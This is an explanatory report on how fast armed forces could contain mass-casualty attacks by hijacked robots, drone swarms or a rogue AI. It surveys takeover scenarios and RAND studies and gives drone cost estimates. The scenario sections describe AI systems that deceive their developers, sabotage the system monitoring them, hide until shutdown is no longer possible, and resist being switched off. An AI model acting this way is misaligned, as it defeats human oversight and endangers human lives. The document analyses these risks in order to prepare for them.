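# Large-scale attacks by robots or AI, and how fast armed forces could contain them

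## The question and the stages of a response

A large-scale attack by robots or artificial intelligence (AI) is one in which machines kill many people before armed forces can stop them. The machines might be built as weapons, or they might be cars, drones and delivery robots that an intruder has taken over and used to attack the people around them. No such attack has happened. Writers have imagined one for more than a century, and since 2025 policy researchers have treated it as a problem of emergency planning, asking how fast people could die and how long help would take to arrive.

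An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone swarm is many drones that coordinate as one force. Civilian robots belong to the broader class of cyber-physical systems, which are machines and installations controlled by software, such as cars and water plants. The worry about all of them comes from their numbers. Campaigners argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* that an army with twice as many guns needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, while one person could activate a whole swarm. That is true at the moment of attack, but somebody still has to build the machines, charge them and bring them within range of their targets, and for a large swarm that requires a factory and a supply chain.

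The death toll depends on how many people the machines kill per hour and on the response delay, the time from the first attack until the killing stops. Machines that kill 1,000 people an hour for half an hour kill 500, while machines that kill only 20 an hour for a week kill 3,360. The delay ends at containment, the point at which the attacking machines can no longer spread or kill at scale, even if some survive. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, defines containment in nearly the same way, as the point at which an AI system can no longer operate freely, even if it survives. He adds a later step, in which responders eliminate the threat permanently, because a surviving system could start again once they lift the restrictions.

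### The five stages of the delay

The delay has five stages: detection, attribution, decision, deployment and suppression. In a hypothetical case, a city has 3,000 delivery robots on its pavements, all of one make and running the same software. At 08:00 on a weekday they begin to ram pedestrians, killing about twelve people an hour.

Detection is the recognition that separate events belong to one attack. Passers-by see the first victims within a minute, but ambulance crews and police log each collision as an accident, and a dispatcher spots the pattern only at 08:25. Somebody has to judge that the events are no longer routine, which is hard. The same difficulty came up in Europe when RAND, an American research organisation, ran tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials and discuss how to handle an invented crisis. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety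 and cyber misuse* lists six issues that dominated the discussions, including when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being an operational problem and become a national crisis.

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out the attack. Engineers at the robots' maker compare the software on a captured robot with their own copy and find an update that nobody at the company wrote. By 10:25 they can tell the police that an intruder sent it, but they cannot yet identify the intruder. Responders need to know enough about the attacker to choose between their options, but they rarely need an identification that would satisfy a court.

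The decision stage covers choosing a response and ordering it to be carried out. The mayor of the invented city can close roads, but only the national government can send soldiers or switch off the mobile network. Switching off the network might stop the robots, but it would also prevent people from calling ambulances. Ministers argue for an hour before they decide to send soldiers.

Deployment brings people, equipment or commands to where they can act. The nearest troops need ninety minutes to arm themselves, drive into the city and take up positions, so they are in place at 12:55.

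Suppression means stopping the machines by disabling them, blocking them, or cutting them off from power or instructions. A hundred teams, each stopping one robot every six minutes, finish at 15:55. If the city had owned 30,000 robots, the same teams would have needed thirty hours. An attacker can exploit this limited rate through saturation, which means sending more machines at once than the defence can engage.

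The delay totals seven hours and fifty-five minutes and leads to at most 95 deaths, fewer in practice because the killing slows as robots are put out of action. Nearly five of those hours passed before a soldier touched a robot. Real responders would also run some stages at the same time. The maker could have tried to switch off its fleet at 08:30, before anybody knew about an intruder, and a commander could have sent troops while ministers were still debating.

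Gruetzemacher divides the work slightly differently, into detection, verification, response and recovery, in line with American guidance on computer-security incidents. Splitting his "response" into decision, deployment and suppression shows how long each step takes when soldiers have to travel. Recovery begins after the machines have stopped killing people, but he warns that the response may also kill people. For example, a power shutdown, one of his last resorts, would cut off life-support equipment.

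### Who or what is attacking

The slowest stage of the response depends on whether the intruder in the invented city is a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system.

In the most familiar case, a state or an armed group attacks with its own machines. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator, and they add that the number has since grown substantially. Attribution should usually be quick, because a large attack needs factories and launch sites and will often follow a political quarrel. However, Turchin and Denkenberger note in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that drones allow anonymity, and a state could attack under another's flag, in which case attribution would delay the whole response. Suppression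 is likely to be slow, because the defenders face many military machines and an opponent who can send more. Turchin and Denkenberger also list the case of a large autonomous army that attacks people after a command error. Its owner would know at once whose machines they were, and the delay would depend on whether a recall order still worked.

Other attackers need no machines of their own because they hijack robots already in use, through an intrusion or a malicious software update. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single update could put millions of robots under an adversary's control, since many of them may share the same flaw. Their table of threats limits lone attackers to a single mass-casualty event and organised groups to several, and includes general warfare only for states. They leave out war robots that a state builds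 for itself. Detection and attribution are the slow stages in a hijacking, because the first collisions look like faults and the attacker may be on another continent. Suppression could be quick if the maker can still reach its robots, since one command might halt the fleet. If the intruder has locked the maker out, somebody has to stop them one at a time. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about future robots with high mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers, and they acknowledge that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

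An attack could also happen without any human choosing to kill. A loss of control is an event in which AI systems act outside human control and in ways their developers and users did not intend. An AI system responsible for such an event is called a rogue AI. The rogue AI that Vermeer and colleagues consider is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. Experts disagree on when, if ever, one will exist.

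Sources also disagree on what counts as loss of control, and some definitions include how hard it is to regain. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining it. Under either definition, an attack that soldiers ended in an afternoon might not count as loss of control. The broader sense of the term leaves open whether people regain control. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no common definition in the literature and proposed three degrees, ranked by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" does some harm, and people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does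 great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control ends in extinction. Armed forces can contribute most in the bounded cases.

A rogue AI could slow every stage. Gruetzemacher notes that some events might happen too fast for human decision-making, and that a system being contained might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. Suppressing the system would mean cutting it off from data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, probably in many countries at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic tools: a global internet shutdown, specialised AI programs to counter the rogue one, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics over a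 wide area. Any government would hesitate to shut down the internet or use a HEMP, and that hesitation is part of the response delay.

Uncertainty about the attacker also delays the decision directly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which players faced an unexplained cyberattack on the United States. They wanted to move against China if China was responsible, build a coalition that included China if terrorists were, and work with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. A government can hardly mobilise against a country and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Gruetzemacher proposes making some decisions in advance, using circuit-breakers for accidents. These would intervene automatically, like the halts that stop trading when a stock exchange falls. Against an AI that adapts to the response, he prefers measures that officials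 authorise and escalate step by step, so the time they take to decide again adds to the delay.

### One city, a global catastrophe, extinction

Whether a response comes "in time" depends on what it is supposed to prevent. An attack that causes mass casualties in one city may be over within hours. A global catastrophe, as Maas and colleagues define it, kills at least one million people across several world regions within minutes to several years. They concede that any such threshold is contestable. Theirs falls within the range left open by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, whose earlier definition might exclude an event with 10,000 deaths and would include one with 10 million. Maas and colleagues needed a number because military scenarios often involve hundreds of thousands or a few million deaths, and a vague definition would leave it unclear whether these qualify. Human extinction would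 involve thousands of times as many deaths as their threshold.

Machines would have to kill almost 42,000 people an hour to cause a million deaths in a single day. Over three years, they would have to kill about 900 a day, so a response that took months could still keep the toll below the million-death threshold. Armed forces might therefore arrive too late to protect the first city attacked but still prevent a global catastrophe.

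Maas and colleagues judge that drone swarms could inflict mass casualties on cities but remain unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, largely because of production limits and cost. Their figures on drone production date from 2019 and 2020, so the judgement needs checking against newer figures. Turchin and Denkenberger also think small killer drones are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, but they count only extinction or the end of civilization as one, so theirs is a much weaker claim.

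### From stage robots to policy studies

Gruetzemacher traces the worry to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, although Butler's machines never take control. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill almost everyone. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military defence computer starts a nuclear war, and machines hunt down the survivors. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released the short film *Slaughterbots* in 2017 and another in 2021. The killers in *Slaughterbots* are small, cheap drones sent by people, rather than machines in revolt. Policy researchers took up the subject in 2025, when RAND published its paper on hijacked robots in September, its exercises on a "robot insurgency" in October and its study of countermeasures in November. Gruetzemacher's framework followed in May 2026. These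 researchers write a good deal about what a government could do after machines turned on people, but little about why they would.

### Why all the evidence is indirect

No large-scale attack by robots or AI has happened, so nobody has measured how quickly armed forces could contain one. Nor has anyone shown that a present-day AI system could mount such an attack alone. In February 2026, according to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI systems at the time were not capable of causing loss-of-control scenarios, and it reported wide disagreement about how likely such scenarios are. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* could cite systems that use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios. It also called for researchers to monitor models with strong offensive cyber skills, such as Anthropic's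 Claude Mythos, for the risk that they could power fully autonomous agents. It described the findings as evidence about component capabilities, which falls short of showing that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

The remaining evidence covers parts of the problem. Written scenarios and calculations follow a whole attack from start to finish, but they are only as reliable as their authors' assumptions. Past mass killings and pandemics provide real death rates and delays, but people or pathogens caused those deaths. Drone warfare shows how well defenders stop large numbers of machines, though an army already at war has already detected its enemy and decided to respond. Incidents with AI agents and hijacked robots provide real detection times, but they were far smaller than a mass attack. Assessments of countermeasures concern tools that nobody has used for this purpose. Tabletop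 exercises test decisions, and Smith and colleagues defend them as a way to explore a problem whose important factors nobody yet fully understands. Their players had two hours, and their decisions could not lead to any deaths.

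## How written scenarios describe a machine attack

Five scenarios published between 2019 and 2025 cover the main ways a machine attack might unfold. In four of them, an AI makes itself indispensable and attacks only when armed forces can no longer stop it. In the fifth, RAND's scenario of hijacked robots, people can see the attack and fight back while it is happening.

### Attackers that wait

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published *What failure looks like*, which imagines a society that hands more and more of its work to AI systems, including policing, government and war. He rejected the stock image of one malicious AI that catches its makers by surprise. In his scenario, some of the systems seek influence, and training does not weed them out because performing well in training helps them gain it. At first they are useful and look harmless. Eventually society depends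 on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together, and from then on behaving well gains them little. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes the first failures, those cause others, and people permanently lose control.

Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". Armed forces cannot reverse it, because they have automated too. Military leaders might find that the machines ignore their orders, and their emergency response might fail in the same way. He also describes a quieter decline, "going out with a whimper", in which AI systems pursue whatever is easiest to measure and people slowly lose the ability to steer their society. A police AI, for example, might hide crimes instead of preventing them. No system rebels, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, so a response would stall at the detection stage.

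The post gives no dates or death toll. Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained beneath it that readers were missing the robot armies in the story. Christiano agreed that they were an important part of the "bang", and guessed that a robot takeover might follow about a year after things went badly wrong. But he thought people had to act before the armies appeared. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, those workers can stop anyone who tries to reverse the delegation.

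In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asked whether AI systems could win if they attacked, leaving aside why they would. He thinks they could, even if none of them were cleverer than a person, because there would be so many. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

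Most of the copies in such a population would at first run in a few places, which people could attack or shut down. Karnofsky's AIs therefore begin by acquiring an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories. They get it by recruiting human helpers or by deceiving the companies that run them. By the time a government recognises the danger, armed forces may hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they would many small countries, because it is too strong. The AIs then go on the offensive with robots, military equipment they have taken over, or weapons such as engineered diseases. Karnofsky does not say how long either phase would last. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time, since in civil wars and revolutions people start fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

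AI 2027, published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has a much more detailed timetable and two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States refuses to slow down because China is only three months behind. An American company deploys 400,000 copies of an AI called Agent-5, unaware that Agent-5 is sabotaging the system that monitors it. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits and becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. In 2028 it persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they overcome their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By the end of that year, AI-managed factories are producing a million robots a month.

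The American and Chinese AIs then agree to be replaced by a joint successor, Consensus-1, and people mistake the bargain for a peace deal. In mid-2030, when both countries have more weapons than ever and the machines control them, Consensus-1 releases engineered diseases that spread unnoticed before they kill. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a slower attack in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, causes a pandemic that gives people cancer, and the victims rely on a smaller version of Sable to find cures. The attack looks like a disease to the people living through it, and soldiers have nobody to fight. After six months 10% of the world's population has died, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Factories later build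 humanoid robots to replace the dead workers. The cancers come back a year later, and people are still falling ill a year after that. The book's pandemic comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video retelling.

### An attack in plain sight

In a RAND paper on hijacked robots, Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee, because people already trust it enough to let it into their homes, streets and workplaces. In their main example, a state or a rogue AGI turns robots, vehicles and drones against a large American port area. Explosions, fire and toxic chemicals put about a million people who live or work there at risk, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Other hijacked vehicles delay the emergency services, which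 lengthens the deployment stage of the response. Robots could also obstruct troop movements.

Recovery from the attack might be slow. Engineers would have to find the flaw that let the attacker in, and people trained to repair the damage might be scarce if robots had taken over their jobs.

The RAND threat table arranges attacks by severity, from stalking and intimidation to general warfare, but has no column for time. The "human-AI-robot insurgency campaign" it assigns to states, for example, could last for days or years. Vermeer and colleagues also do not estimate how long an attacker would need to find a shared flaw and prepare to use it.

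| Scenario | Who acts | Hidden preparation | Open attack | What kills people | Role of armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, "bang" version | Many influence-seeking AI systems | No figure; gradual | No figure; a rapid chain of failures | Failing automated systems, social breakdown, robot armies | Heavily automated; machines may ignore orders |
| Cold Takes | Hundreds of millions of cooperating AI copies | No figure | No figure | Robots, captured military equipment or engineered diseases | Could strike early; later they hesitate |
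| AI 2027, "race" ending | Agent-5, then Consensus-1 | About two and a half years from December 2027 | Hours for most people, after a silent spread of unstated length | Engineered diseases, then drones | Hand their weapons to AI in 2028; no battle |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Sable | The AI hides its part even while people die | At least two years | Engineered disease | Have no visible enemy |
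| Vermeer and colleagues | A state, a group, one person or a rogue AGI | No figure | No figure; from a single attack to a long campaign | Hijacked robots and vehicles, explosions, fire | Fight back while robots obstruct them |

### When a faster response would help

In the invented city with 3,000 delivery robots, every hour cut from the response delay would have saved up to twelve lives. A faster response would also have saved lives in the port attack, where the death rate is higher. People there know something is wrong while most of the potential victims are still alive, so quicker attribution or better-placed troops would reduce the number of deaths.

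In AI 2027, by contrast, people die faster than armed forces could conceivably deploy. If half of the world's eight billion people died within 24 hours, the rate would be about 170 million an hour, roughly 4,000 times the rate needed to kill a million people in a day. Sable kills more slowly, about 4.4 million people a day over the first six months. That would leave time for a military response, but the doctors and officials in the story ask the attacker for help.

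In both stories, a useful response would have to come during the preparation. Agent-5 holds back in December 2027 because people could still switch it off. AI 2027 says humans probably had no plausible chance of keeping control after that month. The attack is still two and a half years away at that point, and a government that has noticed nothing has no reason to shut down its most valuable adviser.

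How much weight these stories should carry depends partly on their subject. They are about extinction or the permanent loss of human control, so they need an attacker that wins, and an AI that can choose its moment is more likely to win. Failed attempts get only brief mentions. Christiano mentions a law-enforcement AI that starts seizing resources and resists being switched off, and Karnofsky expects "scattered incidents" in which AI systems cause trouble and the world carries on using them. Police or soldiers could succeed in these cases, but no author describes one through to its end. Christiano adds that if people get good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into preparing for something worse.

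An AI might also have to strike early or lose its chance, for example if its makers planned to replace it next month. Christiano doubts that events would get as far as a war between a robot army and a united humanity. He argued in his exchange with Shulman that people would lose control soon after that became possible, and that an AI has easier ways to succeed than by winning "a clean war". Shulman imagined a messier result, in which AI systems and their robot armies take over the United States and China while Japan keeps control of its robot forces. Human governments would then still command some robot forces, and how fast they responded would matter a great deal.

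Much therefore depends on whether the defenders' AI systems remain loyal. *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) objects that only one side in the story has "AI superpowers" and that its biological attack is far from certain to work. If cities and hospitals had equally capable AI, they might detect the diseases before most people caught them. Neither AI 2027 nor Karnofsky's scenario tests a defence with reliable AI. The AI 2027 team has the American and Chinese AIs conspire, and Karnofsky assumes from the start that AI systems cooperate against people, though he concedes that a balance of power is a reasonable objection when they do not.

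### Could an AI prepare for so long?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

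The RAND researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Disease was harder to rule out, but one that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach each of them. Extremely strong greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the researchers could not say what part AI would play.

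Vermeer and his co-authors judged that an AI would need to do all of four things to succeed by any of these routes. It would have to adopt human extinction as its goal, gain control of the necessary cyber-physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to escape detection, and keep running without people to maintain it.

The need for maintenance limits an early attack. The Sociable reports that the RAND team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died. An AI that killed the staff of power stations and chip factories before robots could replace them would also destroy itself. It would have to wait for a large robot workforce, and people might notice it building one. In AI 2027, the AI has such a workforce and the other three capabilities.

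However, killing thousands of people would be much easier than causing extinction. A hijacker could do it without meeting all four conditions, since control of enough robots and vehicles might suffice. An AI with no goal of surviving could do it too.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, made a related criticism in its June 2025 reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 people. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million, which is also the threshold for a global catastrophe. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it needed to kill everyone else.

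The comparison is limited because the Dutch had already been fighting for four days, the German army was deep inside the country, and the Dutch expected most of the population to survive the occupation. People who believed that machines meant to kill them all would have less reason to surrender. But the Observatory is right that an AI could take control with far fewer deaths than extinction requires, so the number of people who would survive a nuclear war is a poor guide to how long armed forces would keep resisting.

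Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the preparation could go so quickly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a technology and its spread through the economy, which depends on how fast people change their laws, habits and workplaces. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations will try it on less important work first and any serious faults will show up there.

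If they are right, the least believable step in AI 2027 is the growth of the robot economy. The modern human economy doubles about every twenty years. AI 2027 estimates that the new robot economy of 2028 would double in about a year, even without outside trade. It cites how quickly countries converted their factories during the Second World War, and car factories that produce their own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory buys its steel, chips and electricity from other firms. A robot economy would have to produce those itself or keep buying them from people who could stop selling.

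Trials on less important work would catch an incompetent AI more reliably than a deceptive one. Christiano anticipated this problem in 2019, arguing that if people give more power to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain power. Some organisations are also careless. In July 2025 the company xAI changed its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and published violent abuse on the social network X for hours. The company soon restored it, and millions of people kept using it. A chatbot is very different from a weapon, but the episode shows that the least cautious firms may adopt AI much faster than the average firm.

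A slow spread of robots would offer the least protection against a hijacking, because customers would buy the robots for ordinary reasons over many years before the attacker got involved. It would give manufacturers more time to find flaws, but a single malicious update would still be a danger.

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI 2027 team says that 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI, but not its median forecast. The team thinks much the same events could unfold in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how fast AI improves once it starts to take off than on the date. That answers critics who say the dates are too early, but it leaves open whether factories and armies could change as fast as the software.

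Yudkowsky and Soares defend their ending more than their plot. On the book's website, *Resources for Part II* says that the Sable story "isn't a prediction", and *Why did you pick this setup?* describes it as one arbitrary route among many to the same ending. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and say that such stories usually make the AI unrealistically weak or easy to control. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that even if people secured the internet and the laboratories, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would find another way to affect the world, perhaps by founding a cult or buying robots, so better defences would not save anyone.

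This reply makes Yudkowsky and Soares's view very hard to test, because whenever a critic rules out one route, they can assume the AI finds another. Each route would still take time, and people might notice the AI on the way. A defence that only delayed Sable by a year might not change the ending they expect, but it would give a government another year to find Sable and switch it off.

### What forecasts of mass death measure

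Vermeer notes in Scientific American that forecasters often give a 0 to 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and he doubts that such figures help policymakers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, about both extinction and mass death short of it. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For extinction, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%. Both groups answered before ChatGPT came out, so these figures are a poor guide to what they would say now.

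Even new answers to these questions would provide little information about how fast an attack would unfold. An attack that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, over five years, at around 440,000 a day, would count the same as one that killed them in an afternoon, although armed forces would have years to respond to the slower attack and almost no time to respond to the faster one.

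The forecasts also combine the chance that an attack begins with the chance that nobody stops it. A forecaster who expects a 20% chance of an attack and thinks armed forces would stop nine out of ten arrives at 2%, and so does a forecaster who expects a 2% chance of an attack and thinks nobody could stop one. The two disagree about whether a faster response would save anyone. If machines killed 50,000 people before soldiers contained them, the forecasters' question would have the same answer as after a century without any attack.

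## Calculations of machines, deaths and delay

Forecasts of mass death leave out how many machines the killing would take, what they would cost and how long they could keep operating. A few researchers have estimated some of these figures for small armed drones, mostly while arguing about the film *Slaughterbots*. Their calculations are short, and they disagree mostly because they use different input numbers.

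### The price of a swarm

Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), asked how many drones it would take to kill everyone. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion, assumed that each drone would destroy itself in killing one person, and at first ignored defences and delivery. Small drones with cameras sold for about $30, so 10 billion would cost $300 billion, which he thought too much even for a superpower. The largest military projects, such as a new series of American nuclear submarines, cost more than $100 billion over several years. Taking $100 billion as the limit, he calculated that each drone could cost no more than $10.

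Turchin thought a $10 drone was achievable and a $1 drone possible. He used a manufacturing calculator that cuts the unit cost to a seventh when production rises a thousandfold, or by about 18% each time production doubles. If the cheapest toy drones cost a little under $10 in bulk, that would reduce their cost to about $1.30. But a toy drone cannot find a person by itself. The best self-driving systems of the time weighed kilograms and used around 500 watts, and Turchin expected engineers to need at least five to ten years to fit one on a chip.

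He put the chance that drone swarms alone cause human extinction at about 1%. He gave no date for this estimate and did not derive it from the costs. The scenario depends on AGI arriving late, states building up huge stockpiles of drones, and an accidental command sending them to attack everyone. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe alongside nuclear and biological weapons in a world war.

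The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, estimated the cost of a single large attack in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He supposed that a factory could mass-produce suitable drones for $100 each and that half of them would kill someone. That comes to $200 per death, which he doubled to $400 to allow for delivery. An attack that killed 100,000 people would then need 200,000 drones and cost $40 million.

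That total depends heavily on the inputs. A commenter beneath Aguirre's post objected that a $100 micro-drone can fly only about 100 metres, while consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. If a drone costs $1,000 and only one in ten kills anyone, then with the same allowance for delivery, each death costs $20,000 and the whole attack $2 billion, fifty times Aguirre's figure. A large state could still afford that, but few other attackers could.

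Maas and colleagues compared Aguirre's $40 million with the price of nuclear weapons. An American B61 gravity bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, so the same money would buy eight, not counting the aircraft needed to drop them. Estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues concluded that drone swarms might look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so, and that armed forces might add them to their nuclear deterrents without replacing anything.

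The comparison applies only to a government that already has nuclear weapons. Aguirre points out that a nuclear programme costs billions before it produces its first warhead, and Maas and colleagues accept that drones might be easier to obtain because they need no fissile material. A hijacker pays for neither a nuclear programme nor drones, because somebody else has already bought the machines.

### How many drones the world makes

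Turchin relied on a forecast that shops would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021, with sales doubling every two years. Maas and colleagues report that about 5 million were sold in 2020, and cite a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. The two sources may not count the same products, but Turchin's figure is more than thirteen times as large, and the newer forecast has sales growing far more slowly. At 5 million a year, making ten billion drones would take 2,000 years. Even under the forecast Turchin used, annual sales would not reach ten billion until about 2035, so his suggestion that factories could make tens of billions of military drones in the 2020s assumed a crash programme by some government.

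Maas and colleagues used a 2019 estimate of military drone purchases by the defence information group Jane's, which expected buyers worldwide to acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. These seemed too few to kill a million people.

The war in Ukraine has overtaken that estimate. European Security & Defence, a defence magazine, put each side's use at around 10,000 drones a month, a rate that would reach Jane's ten-year total for attack drones in about six days. Most of these drones, though, are much smaller and simpler than the attack drones that Jane's probably had in mind. According to the magazine, Ukraine set a production target of 4.5 million drones for 2025, and Russia reportedly planned to make between three and four million. These figures are targets, not confirmed output, and a year's use at 10,000 drones a month is less than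 3% of Ukraine's target.

Under Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones, less than half of Ukraine's target for one year. Limited factory output is therefore a much weaker reason for reassurance than it was when Maas and colleagues wrote.

However, most drones in Ukraine are not the kind Aguirre imagined. The most common type on the front line is the first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through goggles that show a live video feed. Flying two million of them at once would require two million pilots. The campaigners' argument that one person could activate a whole swarm applies only to drones that can find and attack people without a pilot. A count of all drones produced does not show how many can do this.

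Maas and colleagues also considered whether counting drones might be misleading, because one large drone could kill dozens of people. They answered that, in that case, the supply of munitions would become the limit. They also noted that a government preparing for war with an equally powerful state might order far more machines than anyone was then buying. In 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones. If half the drones in such a swarm each killed one person, 500,000 people would die, which is still short of a global catastrophe.

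Their remaining argument concerns delivery. A global catastrophe has to reach several regions of the world, and they acknowledge that their cost figures exclude transporting the drones there. Russell (2022) suggested that a shipping container might one day hold a million small weapons, but called this speculative. Somebody would still have to move the containers within range of enough people and open them before anyone noticed.

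A hijacker depends more on the robots already in use than on annual production. Only those that share the same flaw and can hurt someone matter, and they could be a small fraction of the total.

### Would defences keep up?

Aguirre assumes that half of the drones succeed and Turchin assumes that all do, so both calculations depend on weak defences. Paul Scharre, who helped shape the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, disputed the assumption of weak defences in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published a few weeks after the film's release.

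Scharre accepted that the technology existed but rejected four other assumptions, according to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which quotes him at length. These were that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences existed against them, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He argued that every military technology has a countermeasure. The American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones, and "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the drones in the film.

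Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who initiated the film, replied together with Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their response at length. They pointed out that American factories were already mass-producing Switchblade, a small anti-personnel drone, and they expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller and much cheaper. They also thought terrorists could afford them. ISIS had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, which they said was probably enough to buy millions of drones on a black market. On the less favourable assumptions above, a single attack that killed 100,000 people would have used up that entire budget.

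Russell and his co-authors doubted that anyone could quickly develop a cheap defence that worked over a wide area. They cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Few people have ever had a stronger motive to stop an attack, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, which was worse than at the start.

The comparison overstates the effectiveness of defence in one respect and understates it in another. Bombers flew repeatedly, so small losses added up. If each sortie carries a 1.5% risk, a bomber has only about an even chance of surviving 46 of them. A drone that destroys itself flies only once, so a defence that stops 1.5% of such drones lets 98.5% through, and there may be no second raid to prepare for. But the comparison counts only attackers stopped, which leaves out measures such as air-raid shelters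 that save lives without stopping any bombers.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Scharre is right that people can stop small drones, but chicken wire protects only where somebody has already put it up. Russell and his co-authors are right that a defence can exist and still come too late or cost too much to cover a city. Turchin agrees with them, arguing that defences lag behind new weapons because they appear in response to them. He writes that lasers are expensive and need a clear line of sight, guns have a short range, and jammers need large installations. He adds that people cannot live in their basements for more than a few days.

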